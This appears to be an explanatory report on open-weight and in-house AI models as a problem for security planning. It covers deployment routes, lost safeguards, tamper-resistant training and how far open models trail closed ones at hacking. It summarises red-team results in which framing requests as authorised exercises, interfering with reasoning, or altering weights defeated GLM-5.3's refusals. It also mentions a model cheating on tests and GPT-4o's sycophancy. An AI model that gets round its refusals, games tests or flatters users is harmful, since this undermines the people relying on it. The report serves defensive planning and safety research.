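# Open-weight models and in-house AI as problems for security planning and budgeting

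## What are open-weight models, and by what routes does AI enter an organisation?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to them over the internet. Companies now use both kinds, and they also acquire AI inside the software they buy and in tools their staff build. For a company's security team, these arrangements differ in who holds the weights, who sees the data and who can turn the model off.

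### Weights, and where a model runs

The model behind a chatbot or coding assistant is a large file of numbers and a fairly small program that combines them with the text a user enters. The file contains billions of numbers, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Training adjusts the numbers until the model gives useful answers. Afterwards they stay fixed unless somebody trains the model further, which anyone who has the file can do.

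The developer of a closed model never releases the model file. Customers send text to the developer's servers and receive replies, so the developer can refuse a request, ban an account, replace the model or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot see how they use it or recall the copies. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that a closed model is like a helper whom a company supervises, while a downloaded one is like a helper whom "you just get to take home". The developer of a published model also can no longer enforce most of its safeguards.

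Many firms use open-weight models through a hosting company, which runs the model on its own machines and charges by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes technology companies that tried cheaper open models this way to cut their bills. These customers are in much the same position as those of a closed service, because their text still goes to somebody else's computer, but they can move the same model to another host or to their own machines. In ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, Assaf Morag, a researcher at the security firm Flare, sensibly suggests that buyers ask where the model runs, what data leaves the company, who operates the infrastructure, how updates arrive, and whether anyone can audit the model independently.

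### Open-weight and open source

Journalists and executives often use "open-source" and "open-weight" interchangeably. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* uses stricter definitions, under which the developer of an open-source model releases the weights, the source code and the full training data, whereas the developer of an open-weight model keeps the training data and training code secret. CBS News uses a looser definition that counts a model as open-source if its source code is public, so some models are both open-source and open-weight.

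Training data matter for security, but a company with a model's weights cannot look up what the developer trained it on. The company can test the model's behaviour as thoroughly as it likes on a fixed copy. *Revolut molla Claude per un'AI cinese installata in casa*, an article in the Italian technology magazine Digitalic, describes a downloaded model as a box that others built, with training that the user cannot verify.

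As of November 2026, most of the open-weight models that businesses discuss come from China. ITPro lists Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Z.ai (GLM), and says "open-weight" describes their models better than "open source" in most cases. Mistral, a French company, is the usual European example. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also publish open-weight models and sell closed ones.

### Three routes into an organisation

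An organisation can download a model and run it. It can buy software that contains AI, or software that connects to its data and passes them to an AI model. Its staff can also build an application or an agent, which is a program in which a model plans steps and carries them out through other software. "In-house AI" covers both downloaded models and whatever staff build. Bought software is called "third-party AI integration".

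| Route | Who holds the weights | Who sees the data | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | The organisation, along with everyone else who downloaded it | The organisation, and a cloud company if it rents the hardware | The organisation, and the cloud company if there is one |
| Bought software | The vendor, or the vendor's AI supplier | The vendor, and often its supplier | The vendor or its supplier; the customer can stop using the feature |
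| Staff-built application or agent | The developer of a closed model, or the organisation if it hosts the model | The organisation, the developer of a closed model, and any service the application connects to | The organisation can stop the application; the developer can withdraw a closed model |

Revolut, a London-based digital bank, is a well-documented example of an organisation using a downloaded model. Digitalic reports that Revolut began hosting Z.ai's GLM-5.1 in April 2026 and later replaced it with GLM-5.3. The bank uses only the published weights and runs them outside China, so its engineers' code does not go to Z.ai. GLM handles only text, so a router sends requests involving images or screen designs out to frontier models, the most capable ones on the market. Revolut may not own the servers that run GLM. Xataka's *Revolut pasa de Claude Code o Codex* reports that the bank hosts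 the weights on its own infrastructure or with a European or American provider. *Revolut on the Inference Frontier*, by the cloud company Nebius, describes other Revolut models running on more than 200 rented graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing.

One of the main attractions of hosting a model is control over whether it stays available. In June 2026 a US government decision suspended access to Anthropic's most advanced models for almost three weeks, and according to Digitalic the customers who depended on them came to a halt. Digitalic concludes that nobody can switch off a model on a company's own servers, which is right so long as the company owns the servers. But an organisation that hosts a model has to secure and maintain it itself, including repairs and updates. Oliver Simonnet of the security firm CultureAI told ITPro that this adds to the organisation's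 security work.

Bought software gives the customer far less say over which AI model it uses. Cybernews reports that SAP, the German business software maker, recently replaced some of the most expensive AI models in its products, including its internal consulting assistant, with cheaper open-weight ones. After such a change, the software may look the same to the customer while a different model, perhaps on another company's machines, processes the customer's data, so a firm can end up depending on an open-weight model without ever having decided to use one.

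Staff AI projects range from an afternoon's experiment to a research programme. At the small end, *Revolut Built a Trading Desk With AI in 30 Minutes* (Chmiel, 2026) describes two engineers at Revolut's cryptocurrency exchange who connected Claude, Anthropic's model, to the exchange's trading interface through MCP, a protocol for linking models to outside tools. In about half an hour they had a working market-making system, which continually offers to buy and sell. Anthropic held the weights and could have withdrawn the model, but Revolut granted the permission to trade. Most companies need longer than half an hour just to schedule a security review. Practitioners use the term "shadow AI" for AI that staff build or use without the security team's knowledge or approval.

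Large organisations can train their own models. Revolut's research division trains models called PRAGMA on the transactions of the bank's 80 million customers. Revolut claims that, on historical data, they identified the risk of credit default 2.3 times as accurately as its older systems. No outside developer can withdraw these models, but none monitors them either. Revolut has learned how much monitoring matters. According to Air Street Press' *How Revolut runs AI at scale*, the bank's AI platform monitored only inputs and outputs, and nobody noticed when one of its fallback models stopped working.

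### How many organisations use open-weight models

In September 2026 the research institute of Capgemini, a French IT consultancy, surveyed 500 senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, in 10 countries and 13 industries. Marchandon, in *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*, reported for Reuters on 12 November that nearly six in ten planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. According to EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026), Capgemini put that question only to the 259 executives with responsibilities in AI costs, strategy, technology or procurement, and 58% of them, about 150 people, expected more use. These executives are the most likely to be considering cheaper models, and their answers are expectations, not records of actual use. Half of respondents also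 meant to keep closed models for work complex enough to justify the price.

Opinion has probably changed all the same. In a 2025 poll of 1,607 executives at companies of similar size, the same institute found a widespread preference for proprietary AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Execs shy away from open models and open source AI*. That preference doesn't rule out using open models, though. In an earlier survey, McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI*, 63% of respondents' organisations already used some open-source model.

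Traffic counts measure model use directly, but only on certain services. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, open-weight models handled 72% of tokens in September 2026 and accounted for 27% of spending. On Vercel's similar gateway, the shares were 71.5% and 23%, with spending estimated from list prices. The OpenRouter shares imply that an open-weight token cost about a seventh as much as a closed one, which is close to Capgemini's estimate that open-weight tokens are 87% cheaper on average.

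However, developers who use such gateways have already chosen to shop around. The asset manager Vontobel, in *Open vs. closed models* (2026), cites an estimate from MIT Sloan and Georgia Tech that closed models account for roughly 80% of tokens worldwide, and attributes the difference from the gateway figures to people who go straight to the big chatbots. The estimate seems to come from a working paper that Nagle introduced in November 2025 in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. If so, part of the difference may come from when the tokens were counted rather than where. The OpenRouter and Vercel figures also leave out companies that run models on their own machines without a gateway.

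Revolut, one such company, made GLM the default coding assistant for about 2,000 engineers and says that its spending on running coding models fell by about 90% in less than a year. Fifty-six Nvidia B200 GPUs serve the whole engineering department, at about 30 cents per million tokens. TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'* says the bank dropped Claude entirely, but Xataka reports that the Anthropic and OpenAI tools remain available, on a small budget, for the hardest problems. David Abitbol, who runs Revolut's AI infrastructure, calls the frontier models "the exception".

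The 90% is a company's own figure, and Digitalic reports that, according to an outside analysis, it leaves out cloud, staff and monitoring costs. A security team would want to see the monitoring costs. Abitbol also reports that engineers spent 60% less time writing code. Some of that gain may have come from lifting a spending cap rather than from the change of model, since each engineer had $300 a month under Claude Code, which ran out before the end of the month, and unlimited tokens under GLM.

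Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, is a second case. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, says the company moved to GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.7 and now pays half as much while using more tokens than ever (The Decoder, *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models*).

### Threat models, roadmaps and budgets

A threat model is a written account of what an organisation wants to protect, who might attack it, how they could reach it, and who runs each defence. A bank's might list customer records, criminals who want to sell them, a stolen staff password as one way in, and the team that would spot an unusual login. Its writers assume that systems, attack paths and defenders will stay roughly the same until the next revision. Revolut's engineers started on Google's Gemini in January 2026, moved to Claude Code, then to GLM-5.1 in April and later to GLM-5.3. A threat model could list Anthropic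 as one of the parties watching for misuse of Claude Code, but for GLM it would have to list somebody at Revolut instead.

A security roadmap is a dated plan of the projects that will strengthen an organisation's defences, often over one to three years, ordered by urgency and by which must come first. Planners usually base the order on the threat model. They assume that today's ranking of dangers will still be about right when a project finishes, and that the system it protects will still be in use. Suppose a company spends two quarters connecting a closed provider's activity logs to its own alarm system. If its engineers move to a self-hosted model in the second quarter, most of that work protects a service they no longer use, and nobody has planned the logging that the new model needs.

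An annual security budget is the sum that management approves for security staff, tools and outside services. Whoever sets it assumes that prices and quantities will hold for twelve months, and that anyone who adds a new system will have counted the cost of protecting it. AI spending already breaks the assumption about quantities. Uber used up its annual AI budget in the first three months of 2026, The Pragmatic Engineer reports. The consultancy EY (2026) describes fixed software budgets turning into spending that varies with use, because agents reload their material, call on other agents and retry what failed. In Capgemini's survey, 59% of executives said that AI spending had run significantly over expectations or budget, by 24% on average, and only 56% were fully confident of forecasting how costs would change as use grew. Half said their companies had approved AI spending without an adequate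 view of the total, including human oversight and governance. These figures concern AI budgets, but a security team that has to monitor a model someone else chose during the year faces the same uncertainty. Joanna Chen, head of security at the password-manager company Dashlane, warned in IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?* that the finances of models will look different in one year, in three and in five.

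## Which protections are lost when a model's weights are published?

Once a model's weights are published, whoever runs a copy decides which safeguards apply to it, so the protections that last are mostly the ones that user wants. When Revolut moved most of its coding work from Claude to GLM, for example, it gave up protections that Anthropic runs on its own servers. Revolut can build replacements, and has good reason to, because it doesn't want anyone misusing its engineers' tools. Someone who downloads GLM to break into a bank has reason to avoid such safeguards.

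The developer of a closed model can ban users and replace or withdraw the model. It usually trains the model to refuse certain requests and keeps records of use. It also filters what users type and what the model answers, often with smaller AI models called classifiers. Publishing the weights affects each of these safeguards differently.

| Safeguard | Closed model | After the weights are public |
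|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Users cannot reach the weights to change them | Survive in the original file, but anyone can weaken them |
| Input and output filters | Run on the developer's servers for every request | Optional: whoever runs the model installs them or leaves them out |
| Usage monitoring | The developer can look for abuse across all its customers | The developer sees nothing; an organisation can monitor its own copy |
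| Account bans | The developer can shut a user out | Disappear, except on a hosting company's own service |
| Patches | Reach every user at once | Optional: each user decides whether to install a new version |
| Withdrawal | Ends access for everybody | Disappears: the developer can stop offering the file, but copies remain |

### Refusals, filters and accounts

Refusals are part of the weights, so a downloaded model keeps them until somebody edits the weights or trains the model further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on chosen examples, which companies routinely use to adapt a model to their own work. It can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless, so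 a company may lose part of this safeguard by accident.

Publishing a model's weights does much less damage to trained behaviour that protects the user than to behaviour that restrains him. For example, an AI agent that reads email may come across instructions planted by an attacker, and a well-trained model ignores them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly known attacks of this kind, and none ever hijacked it, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). When an automated system kept refining the attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models tested but not as long as the closed American ones. A company running GLM has good reason to keep this resistance, although attackers can practise on an identical copy of the model.

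Filters are separate from the weights. A developer can publish them alongside the model, and they protect an honest organisation that installs them, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out. The original developer and other hosting companies can also filter what passes through their services. Z.ai can guard its hosted version of GLM, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out, but that protection ends when a user runs the model on their own hardware.

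Monitoring and bans work only if the developer can see who is using the model. This matters more in cybersecurity than in most fields, because criminals ask for much the same help as penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems with permission. Anthropic expects the safeguards on its Fable 5 model to block penetration testing, among other activities, until it can better limit access to people it trusts. It says the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A developer cannot check either when people run their own copies of a model from published weights.

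Z.ai tried to combine an identity check with open release. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026 that the company would offer GLM-5.3's most sensitive cybersecurity functions only to verified users, and would publish the model after strengthening its safeguards. Z.ai took two extra weeks for safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The extra testing could improve the refusals trained into the weights, but the identity check works only on a service that Z.ai or a cooperating host controls.

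### Why a release is permanent

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If a similar fault turned up there, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, urge people to switch and ask Hugging Face to remove the old one, which would make it harder to find. But it could not reliably stop people from using or sharing the copies they already had.

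An organisation that hosts its own model may welcome the fact that its copy stays the same until somebody replaces it, but any faults stay too. If a developer finds that one of its models writes insecure code in some situation and publishes a better version, customers of a closed service would get the correction without doing anything, while a bank that hosts the old version would have to hear about the fault, test the replacement and install it.

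Because publishing weights is permanent, the decision to release is also harder to get right. A closed developer can correct its judgement after release, but a developer that publishes weights has to judge in advance what anyone might do with the model, including people who will modify it with techniques that do not exist yet. Casper and colleagues note that further training on a few examples, or longer reasoning, can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised. The sensible precaution is for the developer to train the model to do harmful tasks before release and see how dangerous it becomes. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer has reported such a test.

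### How well GLM's refusals held

The most detailed figures come from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published that September. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a simulated harmful cyber task under four conditions, with 50 trials of each, and counted how often the model began to carry it out. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the results for each condition. GLM never began the task when asked outright, but it began in 64% of trials when the researchers presented the task as an authorised security exercise. Interfering with the model's reasoning raised the share to 92%, and a copy whose weights the researchers had altered to weaken its refusals began every time.

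Fifty trials are enough to tell these conditions apart. The 64% result fits a true rate of about 50% to 76%, and the 92% result fits one of about 81% to 97%. The 0% result on direct requests fits a true rate of up to about 6%. These trials don't show how GLM-5.3 would respond to other kinds of harmful request, but Anthropic also tested its altered copy on three standard collections of them. On two of these, according to Kumari, refusals fell from above 90% to around 3% and 2%, while the model's general scientific ability stayed much the same. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives refusal rates after alteration of 6% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. The two articles may be describing different averages, but both report that few refusals remained.

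Anthropic sells closed models and loses business to cheaper open ones, so it has a commercial interest in this result. It also reports that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. However, customers cannot alter Claude's weights, so the condition that produced 100% on GLM has no equivalent for Claude. A customer could claim to be running an authorised exercise with either model, but the evidence that this fails on Claude comes from Anthropic's test of its own product.

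However, evaluators who do not sell models have found much the same weakness. In July CAISI put 30 openly malicious cyber requests to the earlier GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even when CAISI used the best of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the 10 tasks in which CAISI, without stating a malicious purpose, had it build a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones.

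CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with the weights unchanged from Z.ai's release, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Its test setup also shows who controls a model's safeguards. To measure the full hacking ability of the closed models, CAISI needed special versions, unavailable to the public, with the outer safeguards switched off. For GLM, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on servers it rented.

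SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks and recorded no refusals. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking tests. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in October the security company Irregular ran the officially released GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks on computer networks, and that the model refused nothing and completed three of the attacks.

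GLM may refuse mainly when users openly state malicious intent, which would explain why GLM-5.3 turned down every direct request in Anthropic's test but no task in Irregular's. If so, an attacker may only need to leave out the motive, without altering the weights. The weakness comes from how Z.ai trained the model, not from publication, and another developer could publish a model that refuses more. But because the weights are public, no other safeguard remains when the refusals fail.

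Tom's Hardware doubts that many criminals could use GLM-5.3 this way, because the model needs expensive hardware. It estimates that renting eight Nvidia H200 GPUs would cost about $30 an hour, and that generating 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. This assumes the GPUs produce a single stream of text at 100 tokens a second. At the price per token that Revolut reports for its busy GPUs, the same text would cost around $30. Revolut's figure probably includes text that the model only rereads, so an attacker's true cost lies between the two. The hardware requirement will stop a hobbyist with a laptop, but not a criminal group that can spend a few thousand dollars on renting GPUs.

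Altering the model also has to be paid for only once. Anthropic spent 2,200 GPU-hours, or about $4,400, altering GLM-5.3-Flash. Kumari reports that several other developers released modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. Anyone who downloads one of those pays nothing for the alteration.

### Training models to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that still work when a hostile user has the model's weights. This is difficult because a model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the long first stage in which it processes a huge amount of text, and developers add refusals afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that this later training typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact. Removing the wrapper is much quicker than teaching the model something new.

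Several methods try to make the later training hard to undo, or to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Their developers often report that a model withstood thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other teams attack the same methods, the best of them fail after several hundred training steps, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Methods that resist longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

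*Deep Ignorance* tested a different approach, keeping dangerous material out of pretraining. A team from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in how the training text was filtered for material on dual-use biology, meaning biology that can serve both medicine and weapons. A program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist and passed more than nine in ten without further checks. A small classifier then judged whether the content of the rest was really of concern. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

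The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but close to the knowledge a weapon-maker would need. The filtered models did badly on these questions but as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biothreat-related text. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

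A filtered model that could not answer a dangerous question from memory could still answer it when given a relevant paper, which a model connected to a search engine would have. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material, helped against this. But an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents defeated every defence the researchers tried. They also tried teaching models false facts about the dangerous subject, but could not make that work at scale.

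It is also unclear how far the result extends to the models companies download today. The models in the experiment had 6.9 billion weights, and the team trained them only until the unfiltered one scored 50% on the biology test, where guessing scores 25%. A separate study found filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, a family that includes the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues conclude that success may depend on details of how a developer filters, and that outsiders cannot easily compare cases because developers seldom disclose how much data they removed. Filtering must also happen before training, so if the filter missed something, the developer may have to train the model again from the start.

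How well filtering works also depends heavily on the subject. It seems to work when the dangerous knowledge belongs to a whole scientific field that most users can do without, but it does little to prevent general tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking is especially hard to filter, because attacking a system takes much of the same knowledge as writing and defending one. If a developer removed everything about software flaws from a coding model's training data, the model would be worse at finding those flaws for a bank that installed it. So although filtering is the most durable safeguard now available, it is probably among the least applicable to the danger that evaluators measured in GLM.

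Casper and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the value of resistance to fine-tuning. Even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If so, resisting 10,000 steps is a large advance on earlier methods but still adds little expense for an attacker. The main obstacle might be finding suitable text to train on, and nobody yet knows how big an obstacle that is.

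By July 2026 the field saw filtering as the best of a weak set of options. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". They describe safeguards on open-weight models in general as relatively easy to remove. They still list reliable unlearning as a research problem, and they say that society cannot rely on prevention alone once weights are public.

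### Closed models are misused too

Supporters of open release can fairly reply that closed models do not keep criminals out either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a year-long Anthropic investigation into how attackers used AI in real cyber operations. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) says that people have sought to misuse its platform for surveillance and weapons development. Jailbreaks work on closed models as well as open ones. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning services, which researchers have used to make the models behave harmfully. Closed safeguards can also hinder honest users, since a rule against penetration testing stops professional testers too.

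These facts rule out treating closed models as safe and open ones as dangerous, but a closed developer can learn from a failure and act on it. Guru and colleagues could study a year of attacks because Anthropic held records of them, and Anthropic responded to the misuse it saw with a new classifier, which it can apply to every customer. Nobody holds equivalent records for the people running GLM on private machines, so misuse of open-weight models may be more or less common than the evidence suggests, and the published cases will not settle which.

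Banning users protects less against a persistent attacker than against a careless one. Someone Anthropic bans can open another account, try another company, or download an open-weight model. The value of a ban therefore depends partly on how much less capable the open-weight model is than the one the attacker lost.

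## How soon do open-weight models match closed models at hacking?

Evaluators usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by the open-closed lag, which is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. For hacking, most estimates of this lag made in 2026 are between four and seven months.

Defenders can use the lag to prepare. While only closed models have a capability, their developers can give defenders early access to it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and it restricts access to the model because of its hacking ability. Kumari reports that trusted security teams used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can use it against whatever defenders have not yet fixed.

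### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

The most detailed public estimate is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. It comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which it considered most likely to be the leading open-weight models at the time.

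The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. Eighteen of them suited a person with a technical background but little security experience, and eight suited an expert with more than ten years in the field. The rest fell in between. Each model had five attempts at every task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

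The second test used cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break through step by step. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this test, and the lag of four to seven months describes only GLM-5.2. Defenders are still right to use that figure, since attackers can choose the best model available.

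AISI puts less weight on the ranges because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. It also could not tell why GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11. The model may have lacked the skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going. If the problem was planning, better software for organising the model's work might take it further without any improvement in the model.

In unpublished tests, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Other evaluators agree that GLM-5.2 was close behind closed models. CAISI (2026) also rated its hacking ability equal to Opus 4.6's, and The Next Web reports that SaferAI placed it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

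The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the short tasks that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 solved every time, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers, so the real costs may differ. But at roughly these prices, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the cost of one Opus run, which could make up for a good deal of unreliability.

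### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI's estimate was soon out of date, because Moonshot AI launched a stronger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes tested it on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Each model is given a known flaw and tries to turn it into an exploit, earning credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

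On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in.

They don't convert these results into months, which would be hard to do. AISI reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range "The Last Ones", in April 2026. It finished in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Kimi K3 matched Mythos Preview in about three months if matching means finishing the range at least once, but it had not matched Mythos Preview's average number of steps.

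Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. On 17 September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier, averaged over several hacking tests. Anthropic's tests, which Kumari also reports, support a similar figure. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

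Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside GLM-5.3. In one session, the model worked for about a day with less than an hour of human attention, found previously unknown flaws in a browser, and combined them into a working exploit. The developers of the Firefox browser publish fixes in its source code before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Neither experiment measures how far GLM-5.3 lags behind closed models, because neither included a closed model for comparison, but both show that its ability extends beyond benchmark scores.

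However, on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that was January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. So Anthropic's figures suggest that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the big advance of April 2026, at least in building exploits, while Epoch AI's suggest that it had not.

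Irregular's tests suggest an even longer lag, of about eight months. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security reports that Irregular had seen the same progression begin among closed models with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical.

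| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Closed model or models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, average of several tests | GLM-5.3 | American frontier, including restricted models | About 4 months |
| Anthropic, building exploits | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | About 4 months |
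| Epoch AI, index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |
| Irregular, multi-stage attacks | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2, approximately | About 8 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. Open-weight models do best at finding flaws. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, describes a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 found vulnerabilities about as well as Claude. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures for a flaw-finding test, on which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, however, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. A claim that an open-weight model has "matched" a restricted one may therefore be true for finding flaws but false for exploiting them.

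The lag was also longer on longer tasks. AISI found a lag of four months on short tasks and nearly seven on simulated networks, and Irregular found the longest lag of all on its long scenarios. Taking over a company's network requires a long sequence of steps, so the longer lags are probably the better guide to that risk, although the evidence for them is thinner. The shorter lags are more relevant to the risk of criminals exploiting a single flaw in an internet-facing server.

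Evaluators disagree on whether open-weight models are further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind in general ability and four months behind in hacking. Epoch AI measured an average general lag of four months since January 2026, which is shorter than its figure for hacking. The two comparisons cover different models and dates, but a planner who used the general lag, which the press quotes more often, would overestimate the hacking lag according to CAISI's results and underestimate it according to Epoch AI's.

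Scores from the same test can also mean different things. On ExploitBench, evaluators may count the stages a model reached, the attempts that ended in a full exploit, or the flaws it fully exploited at least once. Mythos Preview succeeded in 14% of attempts, but Anthropic also reports that it built full exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws (51%) across two versions of the test combined. Kimi K3 scored 32% without building any full exploits, because it earned all of its credit in the earlier stages. Comparing Z.ai's 54% for GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview's 14% would give the misleading impression that the open-weight model was far ahead.

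AISI has shown that raising the token limit changes the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the frontier seems to move. If a stronger model makes better use of extra tokens, a low limit hides some of its lead and makes the lag look shorter than it is. To check for this, AISI raised the limit for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks. Each model still matched the same closed models.

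Evaluators' limited effort probably biases the estimates the other way. AISI did not specially tune the open-weight models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Tuning can matter a lot for tasks near the limit of a model's ability. When Anthropic reported its results, only one model on ExploitBench's public scoreboard besides Mythos Preview had built any full exploits. It built two, with the help of proprietary software around the model. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release, but an attacker can keep working on a copy of the model indefinitely.

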